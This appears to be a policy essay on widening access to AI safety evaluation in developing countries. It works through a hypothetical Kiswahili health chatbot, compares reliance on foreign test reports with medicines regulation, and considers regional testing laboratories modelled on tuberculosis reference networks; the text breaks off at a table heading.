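# Making AI safety evaluation available beyond wealthy institutions

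## What testing an AI system takes, and who can do it now

AI safety evaluation examines what AI systems can do, how they behave and whether they cause harm. Developers and governments test models before release, auditors examine particular products, and others look for harm once the systems are in use. A few wealthy countries do most of this work, mostly in English, but people use the systems all over the world. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, ranks India and Brazil second and third among the countries that use ChatGPT, after the United States. A health regulator in East Africa may therefore have to decide about a product that nobody has tested in its users' language.

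### One chatbot and three kinds of check

Suppose a company in Nairobi runs a chatbot that answers health questions in Kiswahili. It pays an American developer to use a language model, and adds its own instructions, a filter that blocks certain answers, and a store of national treatment guidelines from which the software retrieves passages relevant to each question. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore AISI, the country's government testing institute, treats the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it. The term *deployed system* is broader, covering the model and its software plus the data, institution and people through which they affect someone. For the chatbot, that includes the clinics that hand out its number and whoever reads the complaints.

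A *model evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, apart from any particular use. Here, an evaluator might send the American model several hundred medical questions in Kiswahili and score the replies. The scores would interest anyone who wants to build on that model, but they would not show whether the chatbot is safe. As Singapore AISI points out, a model with strong scores can still fail once a company adds its own data and filters and uses it in longer conversations. A model with weak scores can also do well in the chatbot if the guidelines supply facts it lacks.

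An *audit* is an independent examination of a specific system in use or close to use, and it ends in documented findings. An auditor of the chatbot would message it from an ordinary phone, with misspellings and half the words in English, and would also ask how old the stored guidelines are and what happens when a user describes an emergency. Audits vary in independence. Dias distinguishes checks by the developer or operator, by professionals under contract to it, and by outside organisations such as universities and civil-society groups. Auditors commonly call these first-, second- and third-party audits. But NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, also applies "third-party" to outside evaluators who work for private firms, so readers who see the label still have to ask who commissioned the work.

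*Incident detection* begins after release. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. If the chatbot gives a pregnant woman the wrong dose of a malaria drug, that is an incident whether or not a nurse catches the mistake. To detect it, somebody has to connect the dose with the chatbot, report it to a body that collects such cases, and find out which version of the model gave the answer. This is necessary even if the system was tested earlier, because its behaviour can shift as users and connected software change. Singapore AISI calls monitoring after release essential for this reason. The American developer could also replace the model while the company in Nairobi changes nothing.

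### What an evaluation needs

Evaluating the chatbot's model requires access to it, test questions, computing power, people who know both the language and the medicine, a way to score the answers, and a mandate to act on the result.

An evaluator's access to a model limits which questions they can investigate. With *black-box access*, they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. Most paying customers have this access, and it is enough to count how often the model recommends a dangerous dose in Kiswahili. It is a poor basis for finding out why, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, consider it insufficient for rigorous tests of many safety-critical properties. With an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the evaluator can inspect its internals and keep a fixed copy. However, NAAIMES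 warns that compressed parameters or faults in the software used to run the copy can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to spot in overall scores. It recommends a small trial run to check that results roughly match those the developer has published. An audit of the chatbot requires access to the product as its users have it, including its filters and guidelines.

Test questions determine what an evaluation measures. Evaluators can download public question sets, known as benchmarks, but these are often a poor fit for a particular product. For a system that writes medical notes, Singapore AISI recommends testing with summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients rather than multiple-choice questions. Practitioners seem to agree. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) describes a pilot in which specialist firms tested working applications.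 The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to look for unsafe content in public-facing products. They mostly used questions specific to the application. The pilot was fairly small, with 17 deployers and 16 testing firms according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, but it is evidence of how people test real products.

Writing new questions is slow. Dias describes how researchers in India adapted an American test of social bias, which did not cover caste. Before running their first experiment, they checked the existing question templates by hand, employed annotators to judge whether each one made sense in India, machine-translated the set into seven languages, had people verify the translations, and devised new measures. Data protection law can add to the work. National and regional rules prevented AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, from simply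 anonymising personal data, so it has resorted to techniques that leave the data on local devices but are difficult and costly to set up.

The number of questions matters as well as their quality. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance. NAAIMES advises them to do this on one part of the questions and report results only from a separate part, with a rule of thumb of 20 to 30% of the total. With 300 Kiswahili questions, that leaves 60 to 90 for the final score. If the model gets 60 out of 75 right, it scores 80%, but because of sampling error its true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 89%. A ministry could not use that result to choose between two models that differ by five points.

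Running a model takes computing power. When the evaluator tests a rented model, it runs on the developer's machines and the evaluator pays by use. With an open-weight model, the evaluator has to find machines to run it on. These usually rely on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Testing can need far less hardware than people expect. Adan and colleagues describe a study of fetal ultrasound, with scans from hospitals in five African countries, that ran on a single consumer-grade GPU. Although hardware was not the obstacle, a Spanish team led the study, and no African institution designed it or did the analysis.

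Testing an AI system takes people with the right knowledge to write the questions and recognise bad answers. A fluent Kiswahili speaker without medical training may approve an answer that gives the wrong dose, and a British obstetrician will miss a patient's euphemism for bleeding. The evaluator also needs someone who can program and someone who understands statistics. Such specialists are scarce everywhere, and Dias reports that developing countries lose many of theirs to better-paid work abroad.

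Scoring is easy when a question has one correct option. But a chatbot's answers are free text, so the evaluator needs a rubric, a written set of criteria for what a good answer must contain, and someone or something to apply it. Human experts are the most reliable graders but also the slowest. An *automated judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, can be used instead. Human review and automated judges were the two most popular methods in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot. Singapore AISI cautions that a judge may grade the same answer differently on different runs and may share the biases of the system under test. NAAIMES tells evaluators to check the judge's grades against human ones on a representative sample. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 test of AI agents by several government institutes, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.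 An evaluation in Kiswahili therefore probably needs more human grading than an English one of the same size.

An evaluation needs a mandate, meaning that the evaluator, or whoever receives the findings, can refuse a licence, withhold payment or order a correction based on the result. Someone must also decide what counts as passing, because no universal pass mark exists. Singapore AISI suggests naming failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score (telling a woman with heavy bleeding to wait at home would be one), and otherwise comparing the system with its previous version, similar systems or human performance. According to Dias, most developing countries have no AI-specific law requiring such checks, although older privacy or consumer protection laws may apply. One practitioner told Dias that the companies in these countries that have their systems checked mainly have foreign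 clients, and do so because of rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

### Who has these means now

Governments have concentrated their own capacity in *AI safety institutes*, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to test them. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their work as research, testing and guidance. Britain and the United States announced the first ones in November 2023. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

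Ten of these bodies form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, hereafter the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) and the Network's own guidance both list the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Confusion about membership dates from 2024, when Germany and Italy signed the founding statement and looked likely to join. According to CSIS, the American government then announced Kenya as the final initial member. Kenya is the only African member and, according to Dias, the only developing country. India and China have their own institutes or equivalent bodies but are not members.

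Members of the Network do not automatically have everything they need to test AI systems. Adan and colleagues reviewed the Network's three published joint testing exercises, in which several members test the same models, and found no record of Kenya running a model. Kenyan staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers in one exercise and wrote new test tasks in another. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but there is no public record of it having its own computing power. Low income cannot fully explain this, because Canada has no documented model runs either.

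Budgets are harder to establish than membership. Dias lists 2025 allocations of $82 million for the American institute, $65 million for the British, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's, compared with initial sums for trust and safety of roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The American figure is far too high, and Dias's endnote leads to a budget submission to Congress, which is a request for money. Gates and Szakal (2026), speaking for CAISI's parent agency in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's funding at $11 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. IFP, an American think tank, estimates a working budget of about $15 million by adding a year's share of a $10 million loan to a $10 million appropriation.

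The British figure looks too low. DSIT (2025), the institute's parent science ministry, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029/30. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, at least five times what CAISI has. For the remaining countries, Dias relies on a report from October 2024, so those sums are better read as early plans than as money paid out in 2025. A "trust and safety" allocation also may not match an institute's budget. Even allowing for these uncertainties, the British institute has around twelve times the Brazilian sum and forty times the Indian one.

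CAISI's position suggests that developers' cooperation depends on more than money. Its budget of $11 million to $15 million a year is closer to Brazil's figure than to Britain's, but the director of its predecessor told CSIS in 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to work with that institute on tests before release. Most of those developers are American companies, and a Brazilian institute with the same budget could not count on the same cooperation.

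Computing power is very unevenly spread. Dias cites June 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has 75% of the world's GPU clusters and China has 15%, and adds that only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running AI. These shares mainly reflect the capacity to build and serve large models. They overstate the difficulty of testing for someone with a few hundred Kiswahili questions and an internet connection. They are also a poor guide to who can use the machines, since a university in a country with a large data centre may still be unable to afford the rent.

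Knowledge of local languages and conditions is found outside wealthy institutions. Kenya has the Kiswahili speakers and the nurses who know what patients ask. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues examined, African participants often supplied data, language expertise and test tasks, while institutions abroad controlled the computing and the evaluation rules. Neither side has everything needed to test the chatbot well.

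### Medical testing as a comparison

CSIS compares AI safety institutes to the US agency that crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. The comparison suits properties that stay much the same wherever a product is used. But a health chatbot's safety depends heavily on who is asking, in what language, and what care they can get. Testing it is closer to medical diagnosis, where someone has to carry out the test near the patient.

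Access to medical testing is also unequal. In 2021 the Lancet Commission on Diagnostics, a group of 25 experts from 16 countries, estimated that 47% of the world's population had little or no access to basic diagnostic tests. According to the Lancet's press release, in Medical Xpress' *Half of the global population lack access to basic diagnostics* (2021), the commissioners made this estimate indirectly, from data on tests recommended in pregnancy, such as syphilis tests, urine dipsticks and ultrasound, which should be available within two hours' travel. Access was worst in primary care, where only about 19% of people in low and lower-middle-income countries could get the simplest tests, excluding those for HIV and malaria. The commissioners also estimated a global shortage of up to one million diagnostic staff, and found that four American and European companies accounted for half the global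 supply of laboratory-type tests.

Without tests, health workers treat patients for the diseases they suspect. Harvard Medical School's *Working in the Dark* links this practice to poor outcomes for patients and to drug resistance from unnecessary antibiotics. The Commission calculated that reducing the diagnostic gap for six conditions from between 35% and 62% to 10% would prevent 1.1 million premature deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. A regulator who approves the Kiswahili chatbot because of its English scores is also guessing. The low figure for primary care suggests a similar problem for AI, since a well-equipped institute in the capital may do little to help a county health office decide whether to keep using the product.

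AI tests differ from medical tests in ways that affect what wider access would require. A haemoglobin test measures the same substance every year, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot within months, and two providers can serve models with the same name but materially different capabilities. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider and every relevant setting. Pathogens evolve too, but a health ministry can usually use a good test for years. An AI evaluation may need repeating with every release, so a single grant to set one up provides much less lasting benefit than a shipment of test kits.

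Test questions can also leak into training. If the Kiswahili questions appear online, the next model may be trained on them and score higher than it would on new questions. Publishing an AI test to help poorer countries may therefore make it less reliable, which doesn't happen when a method for testing blood samples is published. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private, which protects the test but makes it harder for a regulator or a patients' group elsewhere to inspect or reuse it.

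Finally, evaluators often have no agreed correct answer to score against. A syphilis test, even an imperfect one, has a correct answer because the patient either has the disease or does not. But when a sixteen-year-old girl asks the chatbot about contraception, a clinician, a parent and a ministry official in the same Kenyan town may disagree about whether it should explain the options, send her to a clinic or decline. Whoever writes the scoring rubric decides which response counts as correct, and everyone who later uses the score relies on that decision.

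## Relying on tests done elsewhere

A country can avoid most of this work by using test results from elsewhere. Its regulators would read what a well-funded institute or the developer found about a model, and spend their own money on something else. Medicines regulators routinely use another authority's assessment in reaching their own decisions, a practice they call *regulatory reliance*.

### The case for leaving tests to others

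The argument is strongest for dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone, for example, make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Developers sell the same model in London and Nairobi, so if British testers find that it gives usable instructions for growing a pathogen, Kenyan testers with the same questions will very likely find that too. A second team may catch the first one's mistakes, and perhaps a third is worth paying for, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing. It may even do harm, because the questions are sensitive and each team with a copy is another place they could leak from. In an article that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute says evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold data sets on biological and cyber attacks.

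Limited money and staff are also reasons to rely on tests done elsewhere. If fifty countries each spent the roughly $7 million that Brazil initially set aside for trust and safety, they would spend $350 million in total, about four times the British institute's annual budget. That would fund fifty small teams competing for the same few specialists. A health ministry whose clinics lack basic diagnostic tests also has better uses for $7 million.

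Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, reject this trade-off. They argue that poorer countries need safety capacity in order to develop, and cite a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. (They also put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at $4.12 billion and at 10% of GDP, which can't both be right, since the continent's GDP was well over $2 trillion.) The Costa Rican case shows that weak computer security is expensive, but not that a national team testing language models would have helped. The same money might have done more good if spent on backups. Their better point is that generic frameworks miss local vulnerabilities, although this is mostly a reason to check products where people use them.

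UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a related argument in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports him saying that when countries align how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". Without alignment, he said, incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one. The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026) reports that he made an earlier version of the argument at a summit in India, where he said shared benchmarks let a startup in New Delhi expand abroad with confidence. His reasoning seems to be that common methods make results comparable, so one country can use another's results.

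In the Geneva speech, Guterres also asked governments to back a Global Fund for AI that would build "skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere", and he did not conclude that poor countries should stop testing. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, replies that the argument for relying on tests done elsewhere assumes countries already agree on what safety is. If they align on tests for bioweapons and deception, a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers can still pass those tests and be used in other countries.

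Others who openly defend reliance have mostly had different countries in mind. *Safer together*, from the think tank The Future Society, proposed that members of the Network recognise each other's evaluations, which would save resources and spare developers repeated tests. *Looking ahead* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested that the EU and Britain align their methods enough to recognise each other's risk measurements. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes agreements under which a system certified in one region could operate in another. All three proposals aim to spare companies duplicate work or to link institutions that already test.

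It is hard to find anyone who says outright that Kenya or Bolivia should leave testing to the British. Governments tend to plan for evaluations of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found thirty provisions that give a national authority the duty to evaluate, and another twenty-three that set up safety institutes, toolkits and similar measures without binding anyone. So countries rely on others more by default than by declared policy. A ministry buys a chatbot that the developer has said is safe, and nobody checks. Medicines regulators would not call this reliance, since nobody in the ministry has read an assessment.

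### How medicines regulators use each other's work

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a *prequalification* programme, which evaluates medicines, vaccines and other health products for buyers and governments that cannot easily do so. WHO dates it to 1987, when it covered only vaccines. For a medicine, WHO assesses the manufacturer's evidence, inspects the factories and may test samples. UN agencies use the results when deciding what to buy. A prequalified medicine still needs approval from the regulator in each country where it will be used, and that regulator could easily spend two years repeating the same work.

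WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* describes a faster way for countries to register products that WHO has already assessed. A manufacturer that chooses to take part lets WHO share its findings with a particular country. The manufacturer then sends that country's regulator the same dossier that WHO approved and declares any differences. WHO releases its assessment, inspection and test results through a secure website, where only named staff who have signed confidentiality undertakings can read them. The regulator can still refuse registration, but it commits to deciding within 90 days of getting access and to telling WHO and the manufacturer within another 30.

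This procedure gives the regulator the report behind WHO's decision. Under *recognition*, by contrast, a regulator accepts another authority's decision with little or no review of its own. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, says recognition should be based on evidence that the other authority's requirements are sufficient to meet the regulator's own. Under reliance in the narrower sense, the regulator gives another authority's assessment "significant weight" but remains responsible for the outcome. Singapore, for example, has a shortened route for devices that certain foreign regulators have approved. The manufacturer must show that the intended use is essentially the same as the one approved abroad, and Singapore's regulator can ask for more information before it decides.

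How much work remains depends on the product. WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), a consultation draft, describes four levels:

- The regulator confirms that the product is the same one the other authority assessed.
- It also checks that the findings apply locally. A tablet that is stable in Geneva may degrade in a hot, humid climate, and patients may have other diseases or take other medicines.
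- It reviews part of the evidence itself, with the foreign report at hand.
- It shares the assessment with other regulators from the start.

The draft adds that regulators should rely on an original assessment, never on a decision that relied on someone else's assessment. Otherwise, ten regulators might grant approvals based on one report that only one of them had read.

The procedure appears to save a lot of time. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* puts the median registration time at 90 days, against a conservative estimate of two years for ordinary registration. For diagnostic tests, WHO reported in late 2025 that 38 registrations had taken 71 days on average. WHO also saves time by relying on others. GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations* reports that the average time to prequalification fell from 17 months to six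 when WHO used the review of a strong national regulator. I'd discount these comparisons somewhat, because manufacturers choose which products to enter and presumably choose ones with well-prepared dossiers. The volume is also modest for diagnostics, where WHO counted 41 participating regulators, so the 38 registrations come to less than one each.

Speed would matter little if the medicines were bad. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Better manufacturers are more likely to apply, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the programme, but buyers can still use prequalification to decide which medicines to trust.

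Ecuador shows how a country can adopt a foreign approval without the conditions attached to it. It automatically registers drugs that leading foreign regulators have approved. *The therapeutic futility paradox* (Mena Ayala and Maldonado, 2025) examined 16 cancer drugs that Ecuadorian patients had gone to court to obtain. All 16 had come through accelerated approval abroad, which lets a drug onto the market on early evidence, with confirming studies expected later. Six were under additional monitoring in Europe. Ecuador had registered 15 of the 16 without carrying over the follow-up conditions. Drugs that end up in court are an unusual sample, so we can't tell from this study how often this happens.

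### What an AI equivalent would need

A regulator in Nairobi would need at least four things to rely on a foreign test of the model behind the Kiswahili health chatbot: a report detailed enough to use, proof that the tested version is the one on sale, notice of updates, and a short local check.

AI safety institutes do not issue anything like a marketing approval. In 2023, according to Out-Law News, the British government said its institute would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Regulators elsewhere therefore have no decision to recognise, but they can still rely on the institutes' reports if the reports are good. The new guidance from NAAIMES should help, because evaluators who follow it will define what they are measuring, state what they left out and record each change to their prompts. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results,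 which is the relying regulator's whole job, or how to test safeguards and AI agents.

The British institute keeps parts of its method confidential so that developers cannot game the tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. WHO handles a similar problem with its secure website and signed undertakings. Something like this seems feasible for AI, although I know of no such channel open to regulators outside the Network. Developers also publish reports on their own models, often called system cards, but these are closer to a manufacturer's dossier than to WHO's assessment of it. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. This should raise the standard of developers' evidence, but a Kenyan regulator cannot enforce the code.

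*Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* explains that WHO's procedure for diagnostic tests requires the product to have the same name, version, manufacturing site, components, labelling and intended use as the one already assessed. The chatbot fails that standard because the Nairobi company has built its own product around the model. A foreign report can cover the model at most. It may not cover the model either if the institute tested it with the developer's misuse filter switched on and the company's version runs without that filter.

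It is technically possible to confirm that the underlying model is the one that was tested. With an open-weight model, the regulator can compare digital fingerprints of the company's file and the tested one. For a rented model, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using protected areas of a chip to show that the same code and parameters run in testing and in deployment, without revealing them. According to the paper, current chips probably would not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. A health regulator mostly needs protection against carelessness and commercial shortcuts, so a weaker guarantee would probably be enough. For now, a regulator reading a test report has little more than the model's name and date to identify it by.

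**Notice of updates.** Medicines regulators also find updates difficult. *Reliance into Action* (Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 drug companies about 70 countries. The companies reported relying on the European regulator's work for first approvals in 26 countries, but for later manufacturing changes in only 16. Orembo points out that even the institutes' access to AI models depends largely on voluntary arrangements with developers. A ministry outside those arrangements has no assurance that anyone will tell it about a new version. The simplest remedy may be a purchase contract that requires the Nairobi company to report every change of model and to keep the old version running until the regulator has looked at the new one.

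**A short local check** is the equivalent of checking whether the tablet survives the climate. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which results would change the decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. UK AISI also summarises this advice. Two nurses could ask the chatbot 300 dosing questions in Kiswahili. If they found no dangerous answers, the true rate would probably be below 1% (the usual rule of thumb for the upper limit is three divided by the number of questions). That is reassuring for a pilot in one clinic, but with 10,000 dosing questions a month, it would still allow for up to 100 dangerous answers.

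Current reports therefore partly meet the first condition, and the other three depend mostly on what the buyer or regulator arranges. I think it is already reasonable to rely on these reports for findings about a model's dangerous capabilities. They are not yet a basis for approving a product like the chatbot.

### Keeping the decision at home

Orembo objects that countries unable to evaluate imported systems keep depending on evidence from elsewhere and have few chances to learn how those systems behave in local languages and institutions. A regulator that has never run a test may not notice that a report omits the question that matters most in its country, and over time may lose the ability to tell a good report from a bad one.

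WHO answers that reliance "does not imply dependence". The national regulator chooses whom to rely on and for which products, and it is responsible for the result. Rich countries do this too. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* lists the regulators of Britain, Switzerland and Australia among those that now use others' evaluations. WHO also expects reliance to free staff for work that only the country can do, such as watching for harm after approval, and it describes the shared reports as training material for the people who read them.

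This works well for regulators that have senior staff who can apply foreign findings to local conditions, which the same WHO draft says reliance normally requires. The draft also says that the regulator must keep its expertise in whatever it does not delegate. Reliance cuts the number of experts a country needs, perhaps from thirty to three, but many health ministries have fewer than three people who can read an evaluation critically.

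Medicines regulators can also choose between sources. RAPS's *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* names twelve authorities, including Brazil's and Japan's, whose device reviews other regulators can use while WHO evaluates the twelve more fully. AI has no comparable list and no counterpart to WHO's prequalification team. The institutes belong to national governments or the EU, and *Safer together* warns that a political shift or diplomatic quarrel could end even their cooperation with each other. A country outside the Network that based its approvals on one institute's reports would have even less claim to that institute's cooperation.

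## Sharing a regional testing laboratory

Neighbouring countries could also set up a shared testing laboratory. As joint owners, they would have a say in what it tests, which outsiders do not have at the British institute. They could also employ specialists whom none of them could afford alone. Medicine has long used *reference laboratories* in this way, to perform the hardest tests for other laboratories and check the quality of their work.

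### The case for pooling

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Segun, Adams and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute to serve the whole continent. They cite an international index that found any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, by governments or anyone else, in just 11 of 41 African countries. The index data end in 2023, so the count may be higher now. The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and help governments write policy. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models, which African groups currently struggle to do. Segun and colleagues also want test sets in at least 25 African languages. They do not specify where the institute would be based or who would pay for it.

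Shared languages may be the best reason to share a laboratory. Kiswahili speakers live in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and eastern Congo, so one carefully written set of medical test questions in Kiswahili could serve several health ministries. But even a well-funded institute would cover only some languages. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said Africa has over 2,000 documented languages and her organisation works on 50.

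Orembo argues for an institute operating through the African Union. She doubts that all 54 African countries could build sophisticated evaluation bodies of their own, and thinks a shared one could use the Union's existing agreements, such as its data policy framework and AI strategy. She also wants civil-society groups inside the institute, because they often encounter harms long before formal reporting systems record them.

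The youth organisation Encode proposed a different approach before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues called for AI safety institutes in the Global South, with a feasibility study within six months and groundwork within two years. Their plan pairs new institutes with established ones in rich countries through fellowships, joint research and safety protocols adapted to local conditions. This could give a new institute experienced colleagues from the start, but would tie it to a distant partner instead of its neighbours. Tuberculosis laboratories have tried both distant and regional partnerships.

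### How medical laboratories divide the work

Rwanda's laboratories form four levels. According to *World Health Organization African Region national heads of units of diagnostics*, the lowest consists of 561 health centres, 1,094 health posts and 318 private clinics, and the next is the district hospitals. *Strengthening systems for communicable disease surveillance* explains that each level has its own tasks and written procedures, and the national reference laboratory confirms findings from the lower levels.

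The levels exist because some tests are much harder than others. A clinic can look for tuberculosis bacteria in a patient's sputum with a microscope. To learn which drugs will work, a laboratory usually has to grow the bacteria and expose them to each drug, which takes trained staff and protection against infection. *Tuberculosis laboratory capacity building in the WHO African Region* (Iragena, Katamba and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2015, 28 of the region's 47 countries had the recommended number of laboratories for microscopy, 15 for growing the bacteria, and 10 for drug testing.

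A network of *supranational* reference laboratories sits above the national laboratories and serves other countries. It began in 1994 with 22 volunteer laboratories, mostly outside Africa, and now has 26 plus four national centres of excellence. *Worldwide Emergence of Extensively Drug-resistant Tuberculosis* surveyed 14 of them in the mid-2000s and found that they supported 112 laboratories in 80 countries. They tested bacteria against second-line drugs, which doctors keep for resistant cases and which many countries could not test for themselves. They usually did so only for patients with known or suspected resistance, so the results of the cheaper test determined who got the expensive one. Most of these laboratories were also their own country's national laboratory.

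A reference laboratory can also check the quality of other laboratories' work through *proficiency testing*. It sends out bacteria whose drug resistance it already knows, withholds the answers, and compares them with what each laboratory reports. *Proficiency of phenotypic drug susceptibility testing for Mycobacterium tuberculosis in China, 2008–2021* describes a programme in which results go up to the national laboratory and feedback comes down through the provinces. The study found that most participants improved significantly over the rounds, though tests for some drugs remained unreliable.

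Laboratories that start badly can improve a lot. *First Evaluation after Implementation of a Quality Control System* reports that in a Baltic-Nordic network, agreement on strains resistant to the drug capreomycin rose from 71.0% to 88.9% between two rounds. For ofloxacin, it rose from 88.9% to 95.0%, and other networks improved less. Laboratories may take more care with a sample they know is a test, so these figures probably overstate the quality of their everyday work. A laboratory that is good at one test may also be poor at another, so the European programme evaluated in *External Quality Assessment for Tuberculosis Diagnosis and Drug Resistance* (Nikolayevskyy, Hillemann and colleagues, 2016) had seven separate modules.

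### What the networks achieved, and at what cost

Iragena and colleagues describe the support African countries received from distant laboratories between 1994 and 2012 as fragmented, limited to a few countries, and too narrow to build much capacity. Since then, supranational laboratories in Uganda and Benin have led two regional projects for nearly a decade, with money from the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. All the named authors work in those two countries, so they may favour the regional model. Still, eighteen years of patchy results are a reason for caution about Encode's plan to pair new institutes with distant ones.

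The World Bank financed a broader network in East Africa. KFF, an American health policy organisation, cites a report that put the Bank's initial support at $63.66 million for 25 public laboratories in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda, or about $2.5 million each. The World Bank's *East Africa Public Health Laboratory Networking Project* (2015) proposed another $50 million for Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Burundi. The network did not need a new coordinating body. *Regional Laboratory Networks* (Matu and Schneidman, 2017) shows that the network's regional coordinator worked for an intergovernmental health organisation that dates from 1974.

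It is unclear whether the money made countries better prepared. *Assessing the impact of regional laboratory networks in East and West Africa* (League, Bangure and colleagues, 2023) compared members of this network and a West African one with neighbours outside them. It found no significant difference in any measure of health security or in the amount of COVID-19 testing. Members did score higher on average on all four indicators of national laboratory systems in both regions. In East Africa, the largest of these gaps was in quality systems, where members averaged 3.00 and non-members 1.67 on a five-point scale.

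With five members in the East African network and dozens of indicators to compare, even a gap that size could be due to chance. The analysis would probably also have missed a real benefit of moderate size, and League and colleagues cite earlier studies that found networks useful against individual diseases. So the result does not show that the networks failed, but it does little to justify more than $100 million of spending. League and colleagues suggest that future networks set a minimum capacity for joining and agree on regional measures of success.

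The third medical model is SLIPTA, which WHO's African office launched in 2011 to improve laboratories in steps. Auditors score a laboratory against a checklist and award it up to five stars, valid for two years. A laboratory with five stars can apply for accreditation to the international standard for medical laboratories. The stars give a weak laboratory that would fail accreditation a next step within reach.

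Few laboratories have used the scheme. *Review of the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA)* (Datema, Oskam and colleagues, 2020) counted 314 audited laboratories in 20 countries by April 2019, against a goal of 2,500 by 2020. By comparison, Kampala alone has 954 laboratories. Of those audited, three had five stars and 37 had none. One obstacle was that health ministries choose which laboratories take part, and only 27 of 47 had appointed someone to run the scheme. A laboratory must also score at least 55% on a self-audit to enrol, which keeps out those that most need guidance. French- and Portuguese-speaking countries were poorly covered, possibly because an American programme oriented towards English-speaking countries paid for the first phase.

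Tanzania did much better after it changed the related training programme. *Strengthening laboratory management towards accreditation in Tanzania* (Torokaa, Massambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3 laboratories gained accreditation between 2010 and 2018, and another 47 by 2023. In 2018 the health ministry added three weeks of training on the four tasks that laboratories did worst, supplied templates for their documents, and began inviting hospitals to apply instead of selecting them. There was no comparison group, and eight years of experience must have helped as well. Accreditation was also much less common at lower levels of the health system. In the programme, 24 of 28 regional referral hospitals had accredited laboratories, compared with 15 of 81 district hospitals and 3 of 16 health centres.

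Improving a single laboratory is fairly cheap. *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2* reports that training workshops cost from $1,482 per laboratory in Zimbabwe, where local trainers taught in a central place, to $21,480 in Cameroon, where the training was decentralised. After the training, one Kenyan laboratory spent $36,500 to reach accreditation, with $7,000 going on fees and the rest on improvements. That figure excludes staff time and donated mentoring.

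There is little evidence about what happens when donors leave. Many of these programmes began with time-limited grants, such as the five-year American one that *Weighing the costs* describes in Zimbabwe. Datema and colleagues found the published work on SLIPTA too limited to say whether improvements last, and note that some laboratories in the related training programme slipped after an assessment. They suggest visiting at short notice and deducting points for anything a laboratory has stopped doing. A World Bank evaluation, also titled *East Africa Public Health Laboratory Networking Project*, found that five laboratories in Rwanda performed better when their payments depended on their checklist scores, but it doesn't show how they would perform once the payments stopped. The Ugandan and Beninese projects provide no evidence on this either, since they have had donor money throughout.

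### A design for AI

A shared AI laboratory could divide the work in a similar way. National regulators would do cheap checks close to users, a regional hub would do the work that needs scarce specialists, and a few well-funded institutes would handle the most dangerous tests.

| Level | What it tests | What it passes on |
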